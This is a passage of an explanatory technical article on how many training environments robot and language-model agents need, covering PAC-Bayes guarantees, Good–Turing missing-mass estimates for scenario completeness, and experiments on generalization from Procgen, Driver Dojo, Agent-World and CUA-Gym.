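The guaranteed rates come from a tighter form of the bound than the square-root formula. Between the first row and the last, the guarantee improved by 8.2 percentage points but the controller by only 0.4, so most of the improvement in the guarantee came from stronger evidence. One hundred environments were apparently enough to find good settings among the 50 simple candidates, and no candidate could do much better however large the training set. A neural network has more to learn and more opportunity to memorise, so its results may depend much more on the number of environments, as experiments on the generalization gap show.

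The guarantee is also only slightly looser than the limit from a separate test. If an assessor ran the policies from the third row in 1,000 fresh environments and counted 88 collisions, the ordinary 99% upper limit on the collision rate would be about 11%. The PAC-Bayes limit is 12.1% and requires no fresh environments. The looser limit is worth accepting when each new environment is expensive, for example because someone has to build or scan it.

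At very low failure rates, training environments are a less efficient substitute for fresh test environments. Suppose one of the 50 policies never collides in training and the developer selects only that policy. By the tighter formula, about 14,000 training environments would bound its collision rate at one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. A policy chosen before testing would need about 4,600 fresh environments without a collision for the same bound.

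The bound limits only an average, so a robot whose collision rate is guaranteed to be at most 1% could still collide on every delivery of some rare type. The guarantee also applies to the distribution over policies, not to any single policy drawn from it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic policy may be preferable where safety is critical, and they leave extending the guarantee to such policies for future work.

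They also report that using the bound in training seems to have improved the controller in one case. For the grasping task, they trained one network to minimise the bound and a second, with the same architecture, to minimise only the training cost. The first grasped 82% of 1,000 unseen objects, with a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%. The second grasped about 78%, with no guarantee. The four-point difference is only moderate evidence that minimising the bound reduces overfitting, because it comes from one pair of networks and each figure has a standard error of more than one percentage point.

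### When the new environments come from elsewhere

In a further experiment, Majumdar and colleagues trained a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of at least 88.6%. The real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in a netted area. This result is consistent with the guarantee but cannot confirm it, because 18 successes in 20 trials are also compatible with a true success rate of 70%. The real obstacle courses were also not drawn at random from the simulator's distribution, as the bound requires.

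They therefore derive a second bound for cases where the test distribution *D*′ differs from the training distribution *D*. The developer must state a limit *B* on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *D*′ from *D*. The calculation bounds the failure rate under *D* as before, then finds the highest failure rate possible under any distribution within *B* of *D*.

To try this out, they trained the robot among mostly thin cylinders and tested it where all thicknesses were equally likely. The average cylinder radius differed by 0.11 metres between training and testing, or 41% of the robot's radius, and the divergence was 0.0819.

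| Training environments | Guaranteed rate under the shift | True rate under the shift | Guaranteed rate if trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| 5,000 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

With 10,000 training environments, allowing for the shift nearly doubles the guaranteed upper bound on the collision rate, from 9.6% to 18.5%, although the vehicle performed just as well as one trained on the test distribution. The true collision rate in the training distribution was about 5.6%, and a divergence of 0.0819 could raise that to about 17%. The bound would therefore stay near 17% even with unlimited training environments, because the remaining uncertainty is about where the vehicle will operate.

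*B* is difficult to choose in practice. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they designed both distributions, but a warehouse operator can only guess how much next year's deliveries will differ from this year's. The operator also has to assume that nothing truly new will appear. If the test distribution includes forklifts and the training distribution never does, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

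### Later bounds for learned controllers

Researchers have since applied the same theory to other kinds of controller. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review and tutorial, describes using PAC-Bayes bounds in robotics to certify a trained policy and as the quantity that training minimises. It adds that a meaningful guarantee depends on the statistical properties of the process that generated the data.

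*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines such a bound with neural networks whose structure guarantees stability, meaning roughly that the system stays under control. Experiments on synthetic and robotic tasks showed better generalization. The combination makes sense for safety because the stability guarantee, unlike the bound on average cost, does not depend on a sample of environments.

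*PAC-DP* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayes bound to train *diffusion policies*, which learn from demonstrations to turn random noise step by step into a sequence of robot actions. The resulting policies succeeded more often than ordinary diffusion policies, particularly when there were few data, in experiments that included a real Franka robot. The bound limits the training loss on new data, which measures how well the network removes noise from demonstrated actions. A low loss does not by itself limit how often the robot drops something.

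These guarantees are easy to confuse with another family also called PAC. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results on how many episodes an algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy for a given task. For a task with *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, the number grows roughly as *SAH*³/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. The episode count is what matters here, because each episode shows more of the same task. If the task is one fixed warehouse, the guarantee covers only that warehouse.

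### How many types of scenario are still missing

All these bounds concern performance. A developer may instead want to know whether the log of past deliveries contains every type of scenario the robot will meet. A type is a group of similar scenarios, such as all those in which a person crosses the aisle.

The standard model is the coupon collector, who buys packets of one random picture each and wants the full set. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely types of delivery and the log contains 1,000 random deliveries. Each type has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of never having appeared, so the developer should expect to have missed about 368 types, because many runs repeated a type already in the log. Seeing all 1,000 types takes about 7,500 deliveries on average, and it takes about 9,900 to have a 95% chance of seeing them all.

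Real types are not equally likely, which makes the problem much harder. A type that occurs once in 100,000 deliveries has a 90% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the developer needs about 300,000 deliveries. One such type might not matter much, but 1,000 of them, such as a burst sack of flour in aisle four or a child's balloon in front of the sensor, would together account for 1% of deliveries. This pattern is called the long tail. After 10,000 deliveries, about 905 of the 1,000 types would still not have appeared.

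### A stopping rule for driving data

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use the coupon collector's problem to decide when to stop collecting driving data. They sort recorded traffic into types such as "lane change" and "cut-in" and estimate how often each type occurs. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability and scale down the other probabilities. A simulation draws random scenarios until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The target is the number of draws that is enough in 95% of the repetitions. If the developer has collected more scenarios than that and found no new type, Hauer and colleagues consider the list complete for types at least as common as the imaginary one.

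Three of their four example distributions were fictional, and the fourth came from real driving data. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to drone footage of traffic on German motorways. They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table gives the number of scenarios needed at 95% confidence, depending on how rare the imaginary type is.

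| Data | Known types | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues, fictional motorway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer and colleagues, fictional city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, real motorway | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, real motorway | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, real motorway | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

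Most of these numbers follow from the rule of three, which gives 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 draws. The 332,544 in the first row is about 11% higher than direct calculation gives. The exceptions are cases where at least one known type is about as rare as the imaginary one, or rarer. The fictional city has 15 types with probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, and the simulation has to run until all of them have appeared.

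Roßberg and colleagues conclude that more categories require more data, which they say contradicts the earlier finding that the number of types makes no difference. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the rarest types determine the result in both studies, and finer sorting creates rarer types. When the imaginary type has a probability of 1 in 100,000, it is the rarest in every row, so the number of categories hardly matters. There is also no clear reason to run the simulation until the known types appear, since the developer has already seen them and only the imaginary type bears on whether something is missing.

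Whether a set of recordings counts as complete still depends on how many categories the network sorts it into. For a new type with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the 9,841 training scenarios that Roßberg and colleagues had are more than enough with 64 categories, but less than a third of what the rule requires with 128. Roßberg and colleagues say that they lack a reliable way to choose the number. The network also cannot report that a scene fits none of the categories, because it assigns every scene to the nearest existing one.

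Another weakness of the rule is that it considers only one imaginary type at a time. Suppose 100 undiscovered types each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. After 46,000 random scenarios, each type has a 99% chance of having appeared, but the chance that at least one is still missing is about 63%. A developer who wants to know how often the vehicle will meet something new needs to estimate the combined probability of all the missing types.

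### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on that problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Geneticists now use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The Good–Turing estimate needs only two numbers from the log:

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

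Here *n* is the number of random draws and *f*₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. If a delivery's type appears only once in the log, that delivery would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such deliveries, *f*₁/*n*, is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next delivery will be of a new type.

The expected value of *f*₁/*n* is close to the expected missing mass. A type with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the first and *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the second. These are almost equal when *p* is small, and over all types the difference is at most 1/*n*. In the example with 1,000 equally likely types and 1,000 draws, about 368 types appear exactly once, so the estimate is about 36.8%, which is also the true missing mass. In the long-tail example, about 90 of the 1,000 rare types appear once in 10,000 deliveries, so the estimate is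 about 0.9%, again very close to the true value. The developer can use this method to estimate how often new types will appear, but not to identify them.

If the assessor tests the robot thoroughly in every type on the list, the pfs is at most the failure rate from those types plus the missing mass, estimated here at 0.9%, because at worst the robot fails every time in the missing types. This bound is most useful when the log comes from people making deliveries before any robot exists. Once the assessor can run the finished robot in random scenarios, the zero-failure bound is usually stronger, because it is based on a direct count of failures and needs no list of types.

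*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate is about 0.61/*n*. With 10,000 draws, the typical error in the worst case is about 0.8 percentage points. The error is usually smaller when few types appear only once in the log, but the smallest estimate above zero is still 1/*n*, so 10,000 draws cannot distinguish a missing mass of one in a million from one in 50,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can be relied on to bring the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass close to one, however much data there is.

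### Applying it to driving and software

For driving data, *n* would be the number of independently sampled traffic scenarios and *f*₁ the number of scenario types with a single example. The developer can calculate the estimate without an imaginary type or a simulation. It would also meet a practical need. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated vehicles, found that practitioners keep adding recorded and generated scenarios to their collections but reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) offers measures of how well recorded scenarios cover a described domain, but leaves the completeness of the data to future research.

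The formula applies equally well to random software testing, where a generator produces inputs and a type could be the route an input takes through the program. If 50 routes have each occurred once in 100,000 random inputs, the next input has about a 0.05% chance of taking a new route. When that chance becomes very small, the tester may do better to change the generator than to keep running it.

If there are several places to search, estimating the chance of finding something new in each can help decide where to look next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) studies how to find as many interesting items as possible by making requests to several sources. Its algorithm estimates each source's chance of supplying a new interesting item from the share of that source's draws that produced interesting items seen only once. A vehicle developer could use the same idea to decide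 whether to spend another week recording in the city or in the mountains.

Seeing a type once may not be enough to learn or test it. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore extend the missing mass to types seen fewer than τ times. If this blind-spot mass is 2%, and the robot succeeds in 99.9% of deliveries of types seen at least τ times, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 97.9% to 99.9%. In data from wearable motion sensors, they found that about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples, and they report the same share for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis.

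The idea is useful, but the 95% is doubtful. Although Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method, they computed these results from the observed frequencies. Any type that has not appeared has an observed frequency of zero, so at τ = 1 this method always gives a blind-spot mass of zero. Some of the motion data came from only two people and was cut into five-second windows that each overlapped the next by half. Like consecutive camera images, such windows are far from independent draws. The result also depends heavily on how types are defined, since Pal and colleagues reached 95% only after dividing tilt and intensity of movement more finely.

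The same problem arises with the delivery robot's log. If every exact layout is a type, each of the 10,000 randomly generated layouts appears exactly once, and the estimated missing mass is 100%. If the only types are "obstacle", "person" and "blocked goal", none appears exactly once, and the estimate is zero. A sensible definition lies between these extremes and groups scenarios in which the robot is likely to have the same outcome. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't require defining types, because it uses the loss in each environment.

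### Random draws from the distribution that matters

Both methods assume that the scenarios are independent random draws from the distribution the robot will face. Replaying a fixed list breaks that assumption. Suppose the developer cycles through 100 layouts until each has had 100 episodes. No layout appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate gives a zero chance that the next layout will be new. That is correct for the replay list, but it doesn't measure how likely the robot is to meet a new layout in the warehouse. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that search for new knowledge, makes the same point about generated candidates, where the estimate applies to the generator that produced the sample.

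Running each delivery twice is enough to cause the error. If the developer draws 5,000 random deliveries and runs each one twice, every type in the sample appears at least twice and the estimate drops to zero. Counting each draw once, however many times it is replayed, corrects this. If the 100 layouts were a random sample of deliveries, and 12 types appeared exactly once among them, the correct estimate would be 12/100, or 12%.

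The PAC-Bayes bound fails in a similar way if the developer sets *N* to the number of episodes instead of the number of environments. For one policy chosen from 50, at 99% confidence, the square-root term is 0.240 with 100 environments. Using 10,000 episodes as *N* would reduce it to 0.026, about a ninth of the correct value.

Partial dependence is harder to notice. Ten cut-ins recorded during one traffic jam are not ten random draws from a year of driving. Hauer and colleagues state that their method needs independent samples, and warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenario types found in mountains. Deliberate selection can also make a sample unrepresentative. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their motorway data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common. This is reasonable for training a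 network, but the frequencies no longer match those on the motorway, which distorts the completeness figures.

A simulator that generates a new random layout for each episode satisfies the assumption exactly, but only for its own distribution. The same holds when the generator adapts during training. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) bounds the risk averaged over the environments that a learned generator produces. Neither calculation will show that flour spills happen in real warehouses if the simulator never generates them.

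The assessor can check the assumption with data from outside the original sample. Suppose the log from one warehouse gives a Good–Turing estimate of 0.3%, but 40 of 1,000 random deliveries from a second warehouse belong to types missing from the log. That is about 4% of deliveries, more than ten times the estimate. The estimate may have been accurate for the first warehouse, but the robot's operational profile includes both.

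## Experiments that vary the number of training environments

Training environments can tighten an assessor's bound on the failure rate without improving the robot. Researchers test whether training in more environments improves a controller by comparing versions trained in different numbers of environments. The usual measure is the *generalization gap*, performance in the training environments minus performance in environments the controller never trained in. A delivery robot that succeeds in 98% of runs in its training layouts and in 71% of runs in new ones has a gap of 27 percentage points.

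These experiments are hard to design because changing the number of environments also changes either the number of attempts at each one or the total amount of training. Suppose a developer trains one robot for 10,000 episodes in ten layouts and another for 10,000 episodes in 1,000 layouts. The second robot meets more variety but gets only ten attempts at each layout, while the first gets 1,000. If the developer instead gives both robots 1,000 attempts at each layout, the second trains for a million episodes, and the extra practice may explain any improvement. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing whether the experimenters fixed the total number of episodes or the number per layout.

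### More game levels, same amount of training

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built the 16 Procgen games partly to measure generalization (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Each level's seed determines its layout, its artwork and where objects and enemies appear. The games are deterministic, so the same actions in the same level always have the same result.

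For each game, agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and were tested on levels outside their set. Every agent used the same algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), and trained for 200 million time steps regardless of the size of its set. The measure was average game score. Each experiment was repeated with four random seeds.

All agents trained for the same total number of steps, so an agent with 100 levels could spend two million steps on each, while one with 100,000 levels had only 2,000 for each. Agents with small training sets nevertheless did much worse on unseen levels, and they overfitted strongly in almost every game. Closing the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. Extra practice cannot explain the improvement, because the total amount of training did not change.

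Training on more levels often improved the score on the training levels too. In supervised learning, a larger training set often lowers training performance because it is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to an implicit curriculum. A large set includes levels of varied difficulty, so an agent can apply general skills learned on easier levels to harder ones. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their finding that the improvement began only once the set was large enough for some generalization.

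A small gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels can be misleading on its own. In some of the games, the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both. A robot that fails in 60% of its training layouts and 62% of new ones has a gap of two percentage points but is useless, so the score on unseen levels matters more than the gap.

The number of environments a controller needs depends on the learner as well as the task, so 10,000 levels is not a general requirement. When Cobbe and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 500 levels, the larger networks generalized much better. The smallest network almost completely failed to train on the full range of levels. In the PAC-Bayes experiments, the 50 simple steering rules gained almost nothing from more than 100 environments.

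### Apparent skill on a fixed sequence

Another Procgen experiment shows that a training log can be misleading. Cobbe and colleagues made agents play one fixed sequence of levels, using the easier version of each game, instead of picking a new level for every episode. Each episode began on the first level, moved to the next level when the agent succeeded, and ended at the first failure. An agent could in principle reach any number of levels, but agents rarely got past the twentieth.

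In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and their training scores rose, so they appeared to be learning to play. When Cobbe and colleagues then replaced the fixed sequence of levels with random sequences, the agents showed almost none of this skill, which meant they had learned very little that applied to levels in general.

The setup resembles a common way of training on classic Atari games, where every attempt starts from the same point, and a test track where a robot always drives the same course. Because the agents met so few levels, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fixed order from that of the small number of levels. The distinction hardly matters to an assessor, since having the simulator pick a new level at the start of every episode fixes both problems.

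### Training until the rewards stop rising

A fixed number of steps may put agents with many levels at a disadvantage, because they might still be improving when training ends. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents until their rewards levelled off. They used 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of four grid-based games for several players:

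- In HarvestPatch, six players gather apples that grow back only if some remain nearby.
- In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their goals without colliding.
- In Overcooked, two players cook soup together.
- In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete.

Each training set contained all the levels of the smaller sets, so the comparison was not between entirely different collections of levels. McKee and colleagues ran the training ten times for each set size and tested on 100 separate levels.

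The gap shrank in all four games. Even the step from one level to ten reduced it considerably, and it was close to zero at around 1,000 levels. That is fewer than the most demanding Procgen games needed, but the games, the learning algorithm and the length of training all differed, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference. The experiment also did not hold the amount of training constant. If agents with more levels took longer to plateau, they also trained for longer, and some of the benefit may have come from that.

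The Capture the Flag results show how the benefit tapered off. McKee and colleagues rated the agents with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. The last column of the table gives the predictions from the standard Elo formula, based on the agents' ratings on the test levels.

| Training levels | Rating on a shared training level | Rating on unseen levels | Expected score against agents with a tenth as many levels |
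|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 | – |
| 10 | 882 | 773 | 95% |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 | 53% |

Increasing the number of training levels from 1,000 to 10,000 made the agents only slightly stronger on unseen levels. On the familiar level, agents trained on 100 levels performed best, and those trained on 10,000 were somewhat weaker. Overcooked showed a similar pattern, with the highest scores on familiar levels at 100 and 1,000 training levels. If a delivery robot will only ever work in one unchanging warehouse, very broad training may therefore make it perform somewhat worse there. In Capture the Flag, however, agents trained only on the familiar level were by far the weakest on it. McKee and colleagues suggest that finding the flag on one large map may be too hard to learn when the agent rarely earns a reward.

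Scenarios can also vary in the other actors they contain. McKee and colleagues used a single level and trained agents in populations of one to eight, or up to 16 for Capture the Flag. In larger populations the agents behaved more differently from one another, so each met a greater variety of partners and opponents. This made no significant difference to rewards in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. Larger populations produced stronger agents in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, with most of the improvement coming from the step from one agent to two. Whether variety in other actors helps seems to depend on how much the task requires agents to respond to them.

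### A driving benchmark where 100 scenarios beat 10,000

Training on more scenarios does not always help. *Driver Dojo* (Rietsch, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving simulator that generates random roundabouts, intersections and stretches of motorway and fills them with traffic. The other vehicles vary in size, acceleration and driving style, and some brake suddenly or overlook other cars at a junction. Rietsch and colleagues trained agents on either 100 or 10,000 scenarios and tested them all on the same unseen scenarios. They compared three algorithms: PPO; DQN, which estimates the long-term reward of each action; and FQF, which estimates the whole range of possible rewards for each action.

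They expected the agents with 10,000 scenarios to do better. In general those agents did worse, as these results on unseen scenarios show:

| Road | Algorithm | Crashes, 100 scenarios | Crashes, 10,000 scenarios | Completed, 100 scenarios | Completed, 10,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | DQN | 21.3% | 53.9% | 59.1% | 34.9% |
| Intersection | PPO | 23.9% | 34.7% | 56.1% | 43.6% |
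| Intersection | FQF | 16.3% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 51.2% |
| Motorway entry | DQN | 1.9% | 6.4% | 83.1% | 46.5% |
| Motorway entry | PPO | 14.6% | 18.1% | 75.1% | 70.7% |
| Motorway entry | FQF | 10.5% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 31.8% |
| Roundabout | DQN | 31.1% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| Roundabout | PPO | 35.7% | 33.7% | 43.6% | 37.7% |
| Roundabout | FQF | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 43.1% |

In the remaining runs, the agent left its route or ran out of time. The crash rate was higher after 10,000 scenarios in eight of the nine comparisons, and the completion rate was lower in seven. The differences are large at intersections, especially for DQN. Many of the other differences are only two or three percentage points, which is weak evidence because Rietsch and colleagues trained just two agents for each combination.

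Rietsch and colleagues suspect that the networks were too small. If a network cannot represent the right behaviour for a very wide range of scenarios, updates from one scenario may undo those from another, acting like noise and making learning unstable. They did not test this explanation.

Experiments on Procgen offer some support. When Cobbe and colleagues tried Rainbow, an extension of DQN, the agents at first learned almost nothing. The researchers guessed that the diversity of the levels made the updates too erratic. Averaging the updates over eight parallel workers greatly improved the results, which fits that explanation. PPO also performed much more consistently than Rainbow across the games. In Driver Dojo's intersections, PPO's performance suffered less than DQN's, but the performance of FQF, which belongs to the same family as DQN, suffered least of all.

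The explanation is also incomplete. PPO collected 2,048 steps of driving before each round of updates, or roughly 20 episodes if an episode takes about 100 steps. Twenty random scenarios from a pool of 100 differ from one another about as much as 20 from a pool of 10,000 if the same generator produced both pools, so the updates should be about equally erratic at the start of training. But scenarios repeat more often in the smaller pool, so the agent soon faces the same junction again and can learn from its earlier mistake there.

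Too little training is a simpler explanation. The listed settings give each agent one million steps of 0.2 seconds, or about 56 hours of driving. An agent with 100 scenarios could spend 33 minutes in each, while one with 10,000 had 20 seconds in each, perhaps enough for a single attempt. Rietsch and colleagues also give the computing time for a run of ten million steps, which would allow a little over three minutes in each of the 10,000 scenarios. The Procgen agents trained for 200 million steps. Crash rates between 16% and 54% at intersections also suggest that the agents in both groups were far from having learned to drive.

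Longer training would easily distinguish the two explanations. The agents with 10,000 scenarios should catch up if they were merely undertrained, but not if their networks were too small, in which case larger networks should help. Performance on the training scenarios would also be informative, but the published crash and completion rates all come from unseen scenarios. For now, the result is good evidence that a developer with a small training budget can spread it across too many scenarios, but weak evidence that 100 scenarios would still be better after enough training.

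### What counts as an environment for a language-model agent

Since 2025, much of the work on this question has been on language-model agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. A training environment for these agents is usually an application or simulated world that holds many tasks, so 80 environments may cover thousands of scenarios, whereas each Procgen level is a single scenario.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that researchers use "environment scaling" for three activities. *Trajectory scaling* means collecting more attempts at the same tasks. *Task scaling* means adding goals or starting conditions while the rules stay the same. *Environment scaling*, as they use the term, means adding worlds with different rules, such as different available actions or different effects of those actions. For the delivery robot,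 a new warehouse would count as a new environment only if its rules differed, for example if the robot had to call a lift and wait for permission to enter. By these definitions, the Procgen and Driver Dojo experiments mostly varied tasks.

Two programs may look different to a programmer and identical to the agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a distance between environments *E* and *E*′ that depends only on what the agent can experience:

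$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi\in\Pi} D\bigl(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\;P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\bigr)$$

Here *z*₁:*H* is the record of the agent's observations, actions and feedback over the first *H* steps. *D* measures how much the probabilities of such records differ between the two environments. The formula uses the policy π in a chosen set Π that makes this difference largest. If the distance is zero, every policy in Π produces the same record probabilities in both environments, so the second environment adds nothing.

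Two layouts can have a distance above zero without adding useful variety. If they differ only in wall colour, their distance is positive because the camera images differ, but the robot needs the same behaviour in both. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that the levels they count as unique may differ in ways that do not matter to the agents. If levels vary in many ways but the one decisive feature stays constant, the agent may also learn the wrong goal.

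*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* is a position paper, so its claim that agents need varied rules rests on argument and on other people's experiments.

### Pools of up to 1,978 environments

The largest of these experiments comes from *Agent-World*, in which Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used language models to build 1,978 environments, each combining a database from the web with software tools that read or change it. They trained agents on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments and tested them on four parts of existing benchmarks, covering database work, web search, multi-turn requests and airline customer service.

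The average score rose from 18.4% without any of these environments to 38.5% with all of them. The largest gains came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and scores rose more slowly after that. The slowdown is probably real, because the step from 500 to 1,978 is a roughly fourfold increase, close to the fivefold step from 100 to 500. Dong and colleagues suggest that the early environments supply the most important kinds of interaction and the later ones mainly add finer detail.

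The variety of environments may explain only part of the 20-point rise. The starting figure matches the paper's four scores for Qwen3-8B before the experiment's training, so the step from zero to ten environments includes the effect of training at all. The paper's description of the experiment also doesn't state how much training data each pool had. If every environment brought its own tasks, the largest pool had far more data than the smallest. Half of the rise in the average comes from web search alone, where the score went from 7% to 47%.

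In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared much smaller pools of 50, 75 and 85 environments. They chose the two smaller pools at random and used the same training procedure for each pool, with supervised training on example conversations followed by reinforcement learning. Scores on multi-turn tasks rose with each larger pool for all three sizes of language model. Scores rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85, which they interpret as diminishing returns. This comparison does not show that returns diminish, because adding 25 environments should help more than adding ten even if every environment is equally useful.

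The amount of training data is uncertain here as well. The full pool had 2,575 training conversations, about 30 per environment. If Xu and colleagues left out conversations from the excluded environments, the 50-environment pool had only about 1,500.

EnvFactory's comparison with rival projects shows that environment counts from different sources are hard to compare. A four-billion-parameter model trained on EnvFactory's 85 environments scored 48.5% on multi-turn tasks. A project with 526 environments reached 40.8%, and one with 191 environments and more than four times as much training data reached 45.0%. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the project with 191 environments scored highest, with 51.9% against EnvFactory's 49.0%. The number of environments explains little of the ranking, because the projects also differ in their training methods and in how realistic and reliable their environments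 are.

### Ten applications or eighty

An experiment by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, comes closer to separating variety from volume. CUA stands for computer-use agent, a program that operates software through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Wang and colleagues built 94 imitation web applications, such as an email client, that the agent can use without touching a real website. They then trained the same language model on three collections of *trajectories*, the step-by-step records of an agent carrying out a task:

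| | About 3,000 trajectories | About 6,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 applications | 300 per application | Not tried |
| 80 applications | 38 per application | 75 per application |

The test was OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, including a spreadsheet program and a code editor. Increasing the number of applications from 10 to 80, while keeping the number of trajectories at about 3,000, improved the score modestly. Doubling the number of trajectories with 80 applications improved it substantially more.

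Wang and colleagues conclude that more data alone cannot replace a wider range of applications. To show this, they would need the score for 600 trajectories in each of the ten applications, but the table has no entry for it. If that score matched the score from 75 trajectories in each of the 80 applications, more data would be a full substitute for variety. If it were much lower, variety would make the extra data more valuable. The results are compatible with either outcome.

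The large effect of data volume is also not a good argument for repetition, because doubling the data may have added variety within each application. A single application can hold thousands of different tasks, so the 37 or so extra trajectories per application may well have shown the model new ones. The whole CUA-Gym collection has 32,112 tasks in 110 applications, an average of nearly 300 each.

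The student model in this experiment learned by imitating a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks that the stronger model had completed successfully. Wang and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning because it would have been too expensive for this comparison. A student that only imitates successes never learns from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a second attempt at the same task can go differently and teach the agent something new, so practice in a few applications might help more than it did here.

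A separate CUA-Gym experiment, which did use reinforcement learning, compared training sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, with the same starting model and training settings. After the same number of training steps, all three agents had presumably made about the same number of attempts, but the agent with 1,400 tasks had repeated its tasks more often. The experiment in effect compared variety with repetition at a fixed amount of practice, although Wang and colleagues present it as a study of data volume. The agent with 12,000 tasks reached the highest score, and the order of the three stayed the same throughout training. This is some of the best evidence here that language-model agents benefit more from new tasks than from further attempts at old ones, though the larger task sets may also have covered more applications.

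### Transfer from a single environment

One argument for varied environments is that skill learned in one transfers poorly to others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained language models in one of five text-based environments at a time and tested them in all five. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for models with three and seven billion parameters. "Others" is the average change in the four environments the model was not trained in.

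| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, others | 7B, same environment | 7B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with web search) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

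Averaged over the five training environments, the larger model gained about 41 points in the environment where it had trained and three in the others. Training in one environment sometimes lowered the model's score in another. Its WebShop score, for example, fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after it trained in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues find that transfer depends on what background knowledge the environments require, what the agent observes and which actions it can take. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step and WebShop does not, which may partly explain the drop.

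Transfer was much better within one environment than between environments. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Xi and colleagues report that training on a mixture of environments gave more balanced performance across all five.

The main CUA-Gym models, which did use reinforcement learning, showed a milder version of the same pattern. Their training covered more than 80 applications, some of them desktop programs. The two models gained 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, but only 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, a benchmark of websites that did not appear in training.

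### Separating variety from volume and difficulty

The experiments differ most in what they held fixed as the number of environments rose.

| Experiment | Training environments | Amount of training | Can extra training explain the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 100 to 100,000 levels | 200 million steps each | No |
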